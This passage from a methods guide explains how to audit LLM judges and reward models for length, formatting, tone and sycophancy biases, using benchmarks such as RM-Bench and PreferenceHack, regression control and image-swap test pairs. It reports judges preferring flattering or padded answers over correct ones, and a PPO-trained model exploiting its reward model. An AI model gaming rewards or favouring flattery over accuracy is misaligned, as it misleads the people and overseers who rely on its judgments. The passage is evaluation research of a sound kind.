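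Suppose a judge is right on 85% of the pairs in the top row and 26% of those in the bottom row, and that length doesn't affect its accuracy within a row. Its accuracy would still be 77.7% where annotators chose the longer answer and 44.5% where they chose the shorter one. Even though length has no influence on this judge, the gap is 33 points, about the same as GPT-4o's.

To find out how much of the informativeness gap was due to length, Zou and colleagues made the answers in each pair nearly equal in length. They told GPT-4o to pad the shorter answer with repetition or verbosity but no new information, then kept the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, a reduction of about a quarter. Across four judges and two benchmarks, the reductions ranged from 17% to 39%. Length, or something that changes with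 it, therefore accounts for part of the gap, but not most of it.

However, padding an answer can make a judge less likely to prefer it. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. An answer pasted three times in a row won less than half the time, and so did a version filled with broad, unrelated detail. If judges penalise padding, equalising length handicaps the answer that was originally shorter, which is usually the less informative one. This would lower accuracy on the breaking pairs and raise it on the consistent pairs, making the remaining gap too large. GPT-4o may also have added some information despite its instructions, which could make the gap too small. In addition, the human labels were given for the original answers, and people might no longer prefer the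 same answer once it was padded.

A cleaner option is to keep only pairs whose answers were already similar in length. AdapAlpaca, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, similarly compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length range. Filtering the pairs leaves the text unchanged but shrinks the test set, and the remaining pairs may be unusual in other ways. With either method, the auditor should recalculate the original gap on the remaining pairs, so that a change in the sample is not mistaken for an effect of length.

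### Is informativeness the root cause?

Zou and colleagues go further and write that the gap remaining after equalisation indicates that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. The experiment shows only that informativeness matters when length is nearly constant. To establish their claim, they would need to hold informativeness constant and check whether the length gap disappears. If length had no influence of its own, padding that added no information should have left the informativeness gap unchanged, but the gap fell for every judge.

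In the invented benchmark, where only informativeness mattered, the ratio of the length gap to the informativeness gap was 0.56. This ratio follows from the pair counts, because the more informative answer is the chosen one in 88% of the pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer (570 of 650) and in 31% of the other pairs (110 of 350), a difference of 0.56. The ratio depends on the benchmark and not on the judge, so if informativeness were the only cause of length bias, all five judges should have about the same ratio. GPT-4o, LLaVA-OneVision and Llama do have similar ratios (0.56, 0.55 and 0.50), but Phi-4's is 0.65 and Gemini's is only 0.24. With GPT-4o's ratio, Gemini's length gap would be about 23 points instead of 9.9.

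So something besides the informativeness label affects how these judges respond to length. It need not be length itself, because a two-way label ignores how much more informative one answer is, and judges may differ in how strongly they react to a large difference. The two gaps also changed by different amounts when the researchers applied BIRCH, their corrective judging method, to Gemini, with the informativeness gap falling by 9.2 points and the length gap by only 0.7.

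Hu and colleagues offer some support for a weaker version of the claim. They propose that the quality a judge perceives in a response is the sum of its desirability (correctness, consistency and similar traits) and its "information mass", which they measure as conditional entropy. When they asked for detailed, ordinary and concise answers, the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least often. This result and the one for pasted copies suggest that judges reward added content more than added words. But repetition also makes an answer worse to read, which could hide a small preference for length, and the experiments used only text.

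The available evidence suggests that informativeness predicts these judges' mistakes better than length does and is not just a proxy for length. It is still unclear whether informativeness explains all of their length bias. An auditor can test this by calculating the length gap within each row of a table like the one above. The pairs where the two features disagree are the most useful for this test, but they are usually scarce, and an accuracy measured on 80 pairs can have a standard error of more than five percentage points.

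### One judge, two length gaps

Length bias also varies with the test set. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, paired correct and incorrect solutions to visual reasoning problems. Some pairs contain a long correct solution and a short incorrect one, and others the reverse. The problems have known answers, so the labels do not depend on anyone's preference for detail. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the judges and the length gap calculated from it.

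| Judge | Correct solution is long | Correct solution is short | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 76.9 | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5 | 61.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 60.6 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.3 | 76.9 | −36.6 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B have similar average accuracies over the two groups (56.5% and 58.6%) but strong biases in opposite directions. GPT-4o had a length gap of 32.9 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and has a gap of −8.0 here. The percentages correspond to 325 pairs per group, so −8.0 is only about two standard errors from zero, but it is clearly different from 32.9. One possible reason for the difference is that both responses here are worked solutions, so the longer one is not necessarily more informative. The prompts and the source of the labels also differ. An auditor should therefore report a length gap as a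 result for one judge on one test set, and measure it again on data that resembles the intended use.

Chen and colleagues also include 960 pairs in which a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", is paired with a full but incorrect solution. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each chose correctly on only 4.4% of these, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 23.3%. These scores may reflect a strong preference for explanation, but every pair breaks the shortcut, so there is no consistent group from which to calculate a gap. All the models that wrote the solutions had also failed these questions, and a judge that makes the same mistake as those models would choose the incorrect solution even without a preference for explanation. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B had the best score, 35.5%, probably because it was closest to guessing, as it scored close to 50% on nearly everything else in the benchmark.

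### Regression control as an alternative to splitting

Splitting by several features at once quickly produces tiny groups, since four yes-or-no features make 16. A regression can instead estimate the influence of all the features together, and can use the size of each difference as well as its direction.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this to a benchmark where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The result is a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

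P(model's answer wins) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The model term represents the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is. The coefficient φ measures the effect of length, and the tanh function flattens that effect for very large differences in length. The researchers estimated what the win rate would have been with equally long answers by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities.

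The length correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate by changing verbosity. When one version of GPT-4 was prompted to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Dubois and colleagues also tested a version of splitting that averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers. They compared the methods on how well each method's ranking of models matched the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, and on how much the scores changed when models were prompted for verbosity. Lower is better in the last two columns.

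| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncating bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Average of longer and shorter groups | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Regression control | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

The differences in correlation are small, and the evidence that regression control improves on the raw win rate is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The last column shows a more serious weakness of splitting. The researchers cut nearly all of a set of poor answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This raises the average of the groups' win rates. If 800 truncated answers all lose and five intact ones, slightly longer than the baseline's, all win, the group averages are 0% and 100%, and the balanced win rate is 50% because the five answers count for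 as much as the 800. The same can happen to balanced accuracy in an audit, so the auditor should give the size of each group.

Regression can also mislead when hardly any answers are similar in length, because it has to extrapolate. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but an unpenalized regression gave them a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A mild penalty on φ reduced that to 12.2% by making the regression attribute poor performance to the model before attributing it to length.

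Dubois and colleagues wanted to remove the influence of length to compare the models that wrote the answers, while an auditor wants to measure that influence on the judge. The auditor can fit a regression that uses the annotators' choice and the difference between the responses on each feature to predict which response the judge or reward model picks. Each feature's coefficient then measures its influence on the verdict when the human label and the other features are held fixed. With informativeness as the only feature, this regression gives the weights calculated earlier for GPT-4o, 0.36 for the human label and 1.39 for informativeness.

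*Does style matter?* (2024) works through an example with correlated features. LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, added answer length and three kinds of formatting to the Bradley-Terry regression behind its rankings. It measured each feature as the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large difference (0.33) and 500 against 520 as a small one (0.02). It then put the features on a common scale. The coefficients describe the preferences of human voters.

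| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Adding length to the regression cuts the coefficient for lists by 72%, but adding the formatting features cuts the coefficient for length by only 7%. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that contain them. An auditor who split the votes by lists alone would have found a real gap but wrongly attributed it to lists. The same comparison with informativeness and length would be a useful test of the root-cause claim.

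The regression can also include features that a program cannot simply count, such as tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension of the method, used a Gemini model to label the tone of each answer on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Positive answers tended to win, but very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. A single coefficient for negativity would average over such cases, while splitting by prompt type as well as tone would reveal them.

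Like splitting, regression control is limited by its reliance on the responses already in the data. LMSYS points out that length may correlate with real quality, as when an answer to a reasoning question is longer and better because it includes the steps. Setting the length term to zero then removes part of what made the answer good. Adding more features helps only with confounders that someone has thought to measure, so LMSYS planned randomised trials that would vary length and formatting directly.

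## Building test pairs that separate style from quality

Splitting and regression can only use the responses already in a dataset, and in most datasets longer and more heavily formatted responses also tend to be better. An auditor can instead generate pairs in which style and quality vary independently. One way is to write a correct and an incorrect answer in several styles and test every combination. Another is to change a single feature of one response and measure how the score changes.

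### Crossing style with correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of the first kind for text reward models. Each prompt starts with two detailed answers, one correct and one incorrect, both formatted in Markdown (the markup behind headings, bullets and bold text). GPT-4o removes the formatting from each answer, then condenses the plain version to its key information. This produces three versions of each answer, and pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons.

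| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average of three cells. For a model suspected of favouring long, formatted answers, the easy comparisons are shortcut-consistent and the hard ones are shortcut-breaking, so the accuracy gap is easy accuracy minus hard accuracy. Because all three groups use the same prompts, differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap, though they could explain part of it in a natural test set.

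Hard accuracy can be low even if the model detects every error. Suppose correctness adds 0.4 to a score, detail adds 0.8 and Markdown adds a further 0.3. Between answers in the same style, the correct one always leads by 0.4. But the concise correct answer trails the two longer incorrect ones by 0.4 and 0.7, and only the detailed correct answer beats the incorrect Markdown one, by 0.1. The model therefore scores 100% on easy and normal pairs but 33% on hard pairs. Normal accuracy indicates whether the model can detect the error, and hard accuracy indicates whether the error affects the score more than style does.

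Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence that names superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" instead | No | 4.47 |
| The incorrect sentence plus a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

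Changing the one word that made the answer right lowered the score by 0.01, and then adding a clause that did not fix the error raised it by 0.19. The first two answers still count as a correctly ranked pair, although the Bradley-Terry formula gives the correct answer barely more than a 50% chance of winning. Its chance against the third answer is 45.5%, so that pair counts as incorrectly ranked. A fourth answer, the correct sentence with the extra clause, would complete the test. If the two effects add, it would score 4.67, slightly higher than the incorrect answer of the same length.

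### Where the incorrect answers come from

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in four domains. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted a factual error, guided by a prompt with 23 examples of corrupted sentences. People checked both versions. For maths and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o solutions to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, a refusal is the correct answer to harmful prompts and the incorrect answer to harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

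If a strong model writes the better response and a weak model writes the worse one, a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. Many benchmarks allow this shortcut. RM-Bench avoids it by using the same model for both answers, except on harmful prompts, where an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 wrote the incorrect answers because GPT-4o tends to refuse.

### RM-Bench scores in 2024 and 2026

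In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows five of their top 20, with the gap calculated from the published accuracies.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 42.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 | 31.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
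| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 | 56.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −11.9 |

The Skywork model had the highest average, and its 46.6% on the hard comparisons is the benchmark's best-known result. That figure is this one model's accuracy, although the paper's abstract calls it an average for state-of-the-art models. The last two models have almost the same average and opposite biases. SOLAR leans toward the plainer answer, so the "hard" comparisons are the easier ones for it. The difficulty labels depend on an assumed direction of bias, so an auditor should look at the individual cells before relying on the labels. The cells also separate the two style features. Comparing concise with detailed plain text tests length, and comparing detailed plain text with its Markdown version mostly tests formatting.

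A hard accuracy near 50%, the level expected from guessing, can be an average of very different results across domains. The Skywork model scored 28.4% on hard maths and 30.7% on hard code. The overall figure weights the four domains equally, so the model's hard accuracy on chat and safety must have averaged about 64%.

More recent results show the same pattern in more detail. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 language model, on the Skywork preference data. Its accuracies, averaged over five training runs, were as follows.

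| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| Code | 73.0 | 52.2 | 29.1 |
| Maths | 88.7 | 60.6 | 21.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

Hard accuracy is about the same in chat and code, but for different reasons. In chat, the model usually identifies the incorrect answer when the styles match, but style overrides that judgement when it favours the incorrect answer. In code, the model can hardly tell correct from incorrect answers even when the styles match. Reducing the style bias might be enough to fix the problem in chat, but code also requires a model that is better at finding bugs.

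The normal comparisons can also help decide between the two earlier accounts of judges, in which a judge either switches between following the cue and judging content or adds the two together. Each account can be fitted to the easy and hard accuracies and then used to predict normal accuracy. If the model judges content alone whenever the styles match, switching predicts 76% for chat and 65% for maths, while adding predicts 67% and 59%. The actual figures, 73.2% and 60.6%, are closer to switching in chat and to adding in maths, so neither account fits both domains well.

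Model size made little difference to hard accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the same data, and they scored 41.5%, 42.4% and 44.3%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.6%, the same as the 2024 result for Skywork's own model on that base. Versions retrained to reduce the bias scored between 48.5% and 57.9%, and their overall accuracy stayed about the same. All of these are 2024 language models with newly trained reward heads, so the results describe a common training recipe and not the best reward models of 2026. Wang and colleagues say that a newer series, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, is the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench.

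### Does hard accuracy predict the outcome of training?

Liu and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different preference datasets with the language models trained against them using PPO. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat yielded language models whose benchmark scores depended less on length and formatting. Across tests of maths, code and safety, RM-Bench accuracy correlated with the language models' performance at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an earlier benchmark.

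This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from only four reward models, all with the same base model and training settings. The researchers also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code answers mostly share one style. That is reasonable, but such a choice can raise a correlation if it is made after seeing the results.

### PreferenceHack and pairs that always break the shortcut

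*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduced PreferenceHack, a benchmark with three text splits and three image splits. Each split targets one cue (length, list formatting or a positive tone) and has 920 test pairs, plus 80 examples for adapting a model to the task. In the image splits, the better response is a correct caption for a photograph. The worse response is a caption with an error, such as the wrong colour or number of objects, and GPT-4o-mini has added the cue to it. The table gives the accuracy of two judges that were shown no examples.

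| Cue added to the worse response | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.9 | 22.4 | 1.4 | 18.8 |
| List formatting | 48.0 | 55.8 | 41.6 | 48.3 |
| Positive tone | 92.4 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 82.2 |

GPT-4o chose the long, incorrect caption more than three-quarters of the time. It could have caught the error by checking the photograph, so this is strong evidence that length, or something that comes with it, can outweigh what the image shows. Positive tone misled the judges much less, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to leave out useful information when rewriting.

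The 3.9% on the text length split is harder to interpret. The benchmark's main description says that the worse responses in this split contain factual errors, but according to its appendix, the better response is a short human summary of a Reddit post and the worse one is a repetitive summary of about five sentences by GPT-4o-mini, which was told not to add new facts. The repetitive summary may cover more of the post, and a judge could prefer it for that reason. The label therefore depends on a view about how long a summary should be.

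High scores on PreferenceHack are hard to interpret because the response with the cue is always the worse one. A judge that always chose the shorter caption would do very well on the image length split without using the image. This matters most for methods that learn from the 80 examples. The activation reward model, the paper's own method, adjusts a model's internal activations using a few labelled examples, and it raised Qwen's accuracy on the image length split from 18.8% to 84.3%. The model may have learned to compare captions with photographs or just to reject the longer caption.

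Adding pairs with a long correct caption and a short incorrect one would show whether the judge is just choosing the shorter caption, since that rule would fail on them. Pairs of equal length would show how well the judge detects errors when it can't use length. Anyone reusing the benchmark should also check that the images reach the judge, since the paper's sample code passes an empty list of images.

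### Rewriting a response twice

Both benchmarks need answers that are known to be correct or incorrect. To test features such as jargon or flattery, an auditor can instead make a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. The difference between the reward model's scores for the two versions estimates how much that feature affects the score.

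An auditor can have a language model add the feature to a response and then compare the result with the original. However, the rewrite may also smooth the grammar or add phrases the language model often uses, and these changes may affect the reward model's score. The RATE protocol (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which Reber and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this with a second rewrite. A language model first rewrites the response to have more of the feature, then rewrites that version to have less of it. The auditor compares only the two rewrites.

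Suppose an original response scores 2.0, a longer rewrite scores 2.7, and a second rewrite, which shortens the first to about the original length, scores 2.3. Comparing the longer rewrite with the original would suggest that the extra length adds 0.7. But the second rewrite scores 0.3 higher than the original at about the same length, which suggests that rewriting alone adds about 0.3. The difference between the two rewrites, 0.4, is a better estimate of the effect of length. This correction works to the extent that lengthening and shortening have the same side effects. It can't be exact, because the language model has rewritten one version once and the other twice.

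### Skew, miscalibration and the human preference rate

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this protocol to make the rewritten pairs in their study of five features. They had GPT-4o answer 100 queries for each feature and rewrite every answer twice. They then tested three judges and four reward models trained on the Skywork data, and collected three human votes on each pair.

They summarise the results with two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's. Here is an invented example with five pairs, where the feature is a list.

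| Pair | Score without list | Score with list | Model prefers list | People prefer list | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | No | No | No |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The model prefers the list in four of the five pairs, so its skew is 80%. People prefer it in two, a rate of 40%. The model and the people disagree on two pairs, so miscalibration is also 40%. Miscalibration can never be smaller than the difference between the two preference rates, but it can be much larger. If a model and people each preferred the list in half the pairs, but never in the same pair, the rates would match and miscalibration would be 100%.

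A reward model is supposed to predict human preferences, so its skew should match the rate at which people prefer the same versions. That rate need not be 50%, the value for indifference, because a list can make an answer easier to use and jargon can make it harder to read. Measuring bias from 50% instead changes the reward models' figures considerably.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human rate | Skew minus 50% | Skew minus human rate |
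|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 39.5 | About 0 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 10.1 | 26.4 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −2.5 | 26.6 |

The reward models favor jargon and length about 26 percentage points more often than people do, but show no clear excess preference for structure. Using 50% as the baseline instead of the human rate makes structure look like by far the worst bias and jargon look harmless. Each human rate comes from at most 100 pairs and has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so the 26-point gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance, though smaller gaps may be.

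On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and about 15% for structure. The reward models preferred the more sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, so they often favoured the sycophantic answer where people did not. The judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

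The reward models disagreed with people on only 15% of the structure pairs, but that doesn't show that the models can tell when a list is appropriate. If people preferred the structured version in about 89.5% of pairs, a rule that always chose it would disagree with them on only 10.5%. To test whether the models can tell, an auditor would need more queries for which people prefer prose.

The human majority is also a noisy reference. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which gave 85.7% agreement for vagueness but only 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three voters choosing at random between the two answers would average 75%. Voters could also choose a tie, which may have lowered the figures slightly. People preferred the shorter version overall, but their votes contain little information about which answers should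 have been longer. Even an excellent reward model would have high miscalibration on such pairs, so for length, comparing preference rates is more informative.

Using people as the reference can also hide bias. If annotators themselves give too much credit to flattery or confident formatting, a reward model that copies them will appear unbiased. An auditor who cares more about accuracy than about human approval needs pairs with a verified right answer, as in RM-Bench.

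Skew also ignores the size of each difference. A model that adds 0.01 to the score of every response with a list has a skew of 100%, and so does one that adds 3, but only the second is likely to change which of 64 responses best-of-n selection returns. The auditor should therefore also report the average score difference and the typical spread of scores among responses to the same prompt.

### How constructed pairs can mislead

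#### Summaries that drop content

Correct chat answers in RM-Bench average 351 tokens in the detailed plain version and 40 in the concise version. A hard comparison in chat may therefore pair a 40-token correct answer with a 400-token answer that contains one error, and a reader who wanted an explanation could reasonably prefer the longer one. The concise and detailed versions are closer in length in maths (319 and 500 tokens) and code (503 and 628), so this objection applies less to hard accuracy in those domains.

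Removing the Markdown seems to have also removed content. GPT-4o was told to leave the content unchanged, but the correct safety answers shrank from 385 tokens to 172, which is more than removing formatting marks is likely to explain. The normal comparisons aren't fully balanced in length either, because the detailed incorrect answers in chat are about 16% longer than the correct ones. Before using pairs like these, an auditor should have people read a sample of the shortened versions to check that the correct answer is still adequate and the incorrect one still contains its error.

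#### Rewrites that change more than one feature

Two sample pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues differ in more than the feature they are meant to test. In the length pair, the short version is a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol, so it also has more information and more jargon. In the vagueness pair, only the vague answer has labelled headings, so a preference for it could be a preference for structure.

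A language model told to change only one feature may still change others. The auditor can measure all five features on both versions of each response, discard pairs in which a second feature changed too much, and use regression to adjust for the smaller changes that remain.

The prompts also need checking. In the appendix to the five-feature study, the prompt for removing structure is identical to the prompt for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers did use that prompt, the second rewrite might have kept its lists, and the 89.5% would not measure a preference for structure. Counting the lists in the two versions would show whether the rewrite removed them.

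#### One model writing all the text

GPT-4o wrote nearly all of RM-Bench and all the rewrites in the five-feature study, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the biased responses in PreferenceHack. Results from these tests may not hold for text by other models or by people. They could also favour reward models that have already learned GPT-4o's style. Liu and colleagues reply that none of the reward models they tested was built on GPT-4o, but a reward model can also learn that style from its preference data. GPT-4o was also one of the judges in the five-feature study, so it rated its own rewrites. Repeating part of the test with a different writer would show how much the results depend on which writer is used.

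#### Features that nobody included

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias that their nine comparisons can't measure. They also mention that a reward model might favour particular phrases, such as "think step by step". The five-feature study tests more features, but only on single questions in English.

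A reward model can therefore do well on the tested features and still rely on other shortcuts. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ODIN, which trains separate reward functions for quality and length. When they used PPO to optimise a language model against ODIN, with prompts from a different source than the training data, the score from a larger reference reward model still fell. The language model had evidently learned to exploit something other than length. A text-only proxy can cover cues that the test pairs don't name, so an audit of a vision-language reward model benefits from using both.

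### Keeping the text and swapping the image

An auditor can test whether a reward model uses the image by keeping the question and both responses the same and changing the picture so that the other response becomes correct. In the chairs example from the first section, "Three" is the better answer with one photo, and the longer answer, which mentions four chairs, an oak table and a window, is better with the other.

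In this design, each response is chosen with one image and rejected with the other, so no textual cue can predict the label. This includes length, tone, traces of the writing process and cues nobody has identified. A model that ignores the image prefers the same response both times, unless it scores the two equally, so it gets exactly one of the two comparisons right, for a pairwise accuracy of 50%. Random guessing gets both right 25% of the time.

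The scores also show how much the text and the image each contribute. Let d₁ be the score of the first response minus the score of the second with the first image, and let d₂ be the same difference with the second image. Then

text preference = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

image effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

The model gets both comparisons right only if the image effect is larger than the magnitude of the text preference. Suppose "Three" leads by 0.8 with the photo of three chairs and still leads by 0.3 with the photo of four. The text preference is 0.55 in favour of the short answer, and the image effect is 0.25. This model responds to the image, but too weakly to reverse its preference. A test that recorded only which answer scored higher could not distinguish it from a model that ignores the image.

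Making such sets is harder than rewriting text. Both responses must be plausible for both images, and exactly one must be right for each. Any incidental claim must also hold in both images, so the oak table and the window must appear in each. The images should otherwise be similar, or the second comparison may be harder because its chairs are partly hidden. People should confirm the reversed label while looking at the new image. The auditor should also ask the model to count the chairs, since a model that can't will fail for a reason unrelated to shortcuts.

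The visual question answering data that Goyal and colleagues balanced in 2016 already contains suitable material. It pairs a question with two images that have different answers, and those answers can serve as the responses. The answers are very short, though, so an auditor would have to expand them to resemble the responses a reward model normally scores, without adding claims that are true of only one image.

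Other tests resemble this design but lack the reversal. PreferenceHack keeps the photograph and changes the caption, so a textual cue can still identify the worse response. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the images from an unrelated example, which usually makes both responses wrong and leaves no correct choice to measure accuracy against. MDPO added a comparison in which the original image should be preferred to a cropped one. This tests whether the image affects the score, but not whether it can change which response wins.

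An auditor can combine the image swap with the style variations in RM-Bench. Two captions, each in a short and a long version, and two images, each matching a different caption, give eight comparisons. Two of them pair a short correct caption with a long incorrect one, as PreferenceHack does. Two pair a long correct caption with a short incorrect one, and the remaining four match the lengths. A model that always prefers the shorter caption would get the first two right and the next two wrong, while one that compares the captions with the image would get all eight right.

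## How large a gap appears without any shortcut

A reward model that uses no text-only shortcut can still have a nonzero SFD, because mislabelled and hard pairs also produce a gap. SFD alone therefore does not measure how much a model depends on such shortcuts, although Li and colleagues write that it "directly quantifies" this. An auditor also needs to estimate the null gap, which is the gap a shortcut-free model would show on the same pairs.

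### Wrong labels and hard pairs

The accuracies in the next two examples are invented. In both, the full model and the text-only proxy use only legitimate evidence and make their mistakes independently.

Suppose the full model identifies the truly better response in 90% of pairs, the proxy does so in 80%, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. On a mislabelled pair, a model that is right about quality counts as wrong. Out of 1,000 pairs:

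| | Pairs | Proxy matches label | Full model also matches | Proxy contradicts label | Full model matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 900 | 720 | 648 | 180 | 162 |
| Wrong label | 100 | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 740 | 650 | 260 | 170 |

The full model's accuracy is 87.8% (650/740) where the proxy succeeds and 65.4% (170/260) where it fails, a gap of 22 points. With correct labels, accuracy would have been 90% in both groups. The gap appears because 31% of the pairs in the failure group are mislabelled, compared with only 3% in the success group.

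Now suppose that all the labels are correct but half the pairs are easy and half are hard. Both models are right on 95% of the easy pairs. On the hard ones, the full model is right 65% of the time and the proxy 55%. Out of 4,000 pairs:

| | Pairs | Proxy right | Full model also right | Proxy wrong | Full model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,805 | 100 | 95 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 1,100 | 715 | 900 | 585 |
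| All | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,520 | 1,000 | 680 |

Accuracy is 2,520/3,000 = 84% in the success group and 680/1,000 = 68% in the failure group, so the gap is 16 points. If 10% of these labels were also wrong, the figures would be 82% and 55%, and the gap would be 27 points.

The lowest published SFD value (14.2) is smaller than all three of these null gaps, so on its own it is poor evidence of a shortcut. The average (39.5) is well above them.

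The comparison is more favourable to Li and colleagues at the accuracies they actually observed. For any two models,

gap = (share of pairs both get right − A × p) / (p × (1 − p))

where A is the full model's accuracy and p is the proxy's. In the label-error example this is (0.65 − 0.82 × 0.74) / (0.74 × 0.26), or 0.22. Label errors produce a large gap only when both models are usually right about quality, and the models in the published transfers were weaker than the invented ones. With the average out-of-distribution accuracy of 68.1% and a proxy that is right on 60% of pairs (an assumed figure), 10% wrong labels would produce a gap of only 4 points. About 30% of the labels would have to be wrong to produce 39.5.

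Differences in difficulty can also produce only a limited gap. If both models do at least as well as guessing on every kind of pair, no mixture of easy and hard pairs can produce a gap above 13 points at those accuracies, or above about 19 points if 10% of the labels are also wrong. The full model's accuracy in the failure group would then be at least 57%, compared with the earlier estimate of 44% for a typical transfer. An accuracy clearly below 50% in the failure group is harder to explain away than a large gap, because it means something is leading the full model to the wrong answer on those pairs.

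These limits assume that the two models make mistakes independently on examples of equal difficulty, which is doubtful because the models share their starting weights and training pairs. Shared mistakes would raise the null gap, but the accuracies alone are not enough to calculate by how much.

Random label errors also produce a gap when the auditor splits the pairs by a named feature. If 10% of the labels in MLLM-as-a-Judge were wrong, the more informative answer would be the better one in 72.5% of pairs, not the 68% that the labels show. Mislabelled pairs would make up 4% of the consistent group and 23% of the breaking group. An unbiased judge with GPT-4o's overall accuracy would then have an informativeness gap of about 8 points. GPT-4o's gap was 59 points, so such errors could explain only a small part of it.

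The 10% is an assumption, because Zou and colleagues do not report how many labels they corrected. In one VL-RewardBench example, the photo shows several ski tracks in the snow, but the annotators preferred the answer that there was only one.

### Putting an interval on the gap

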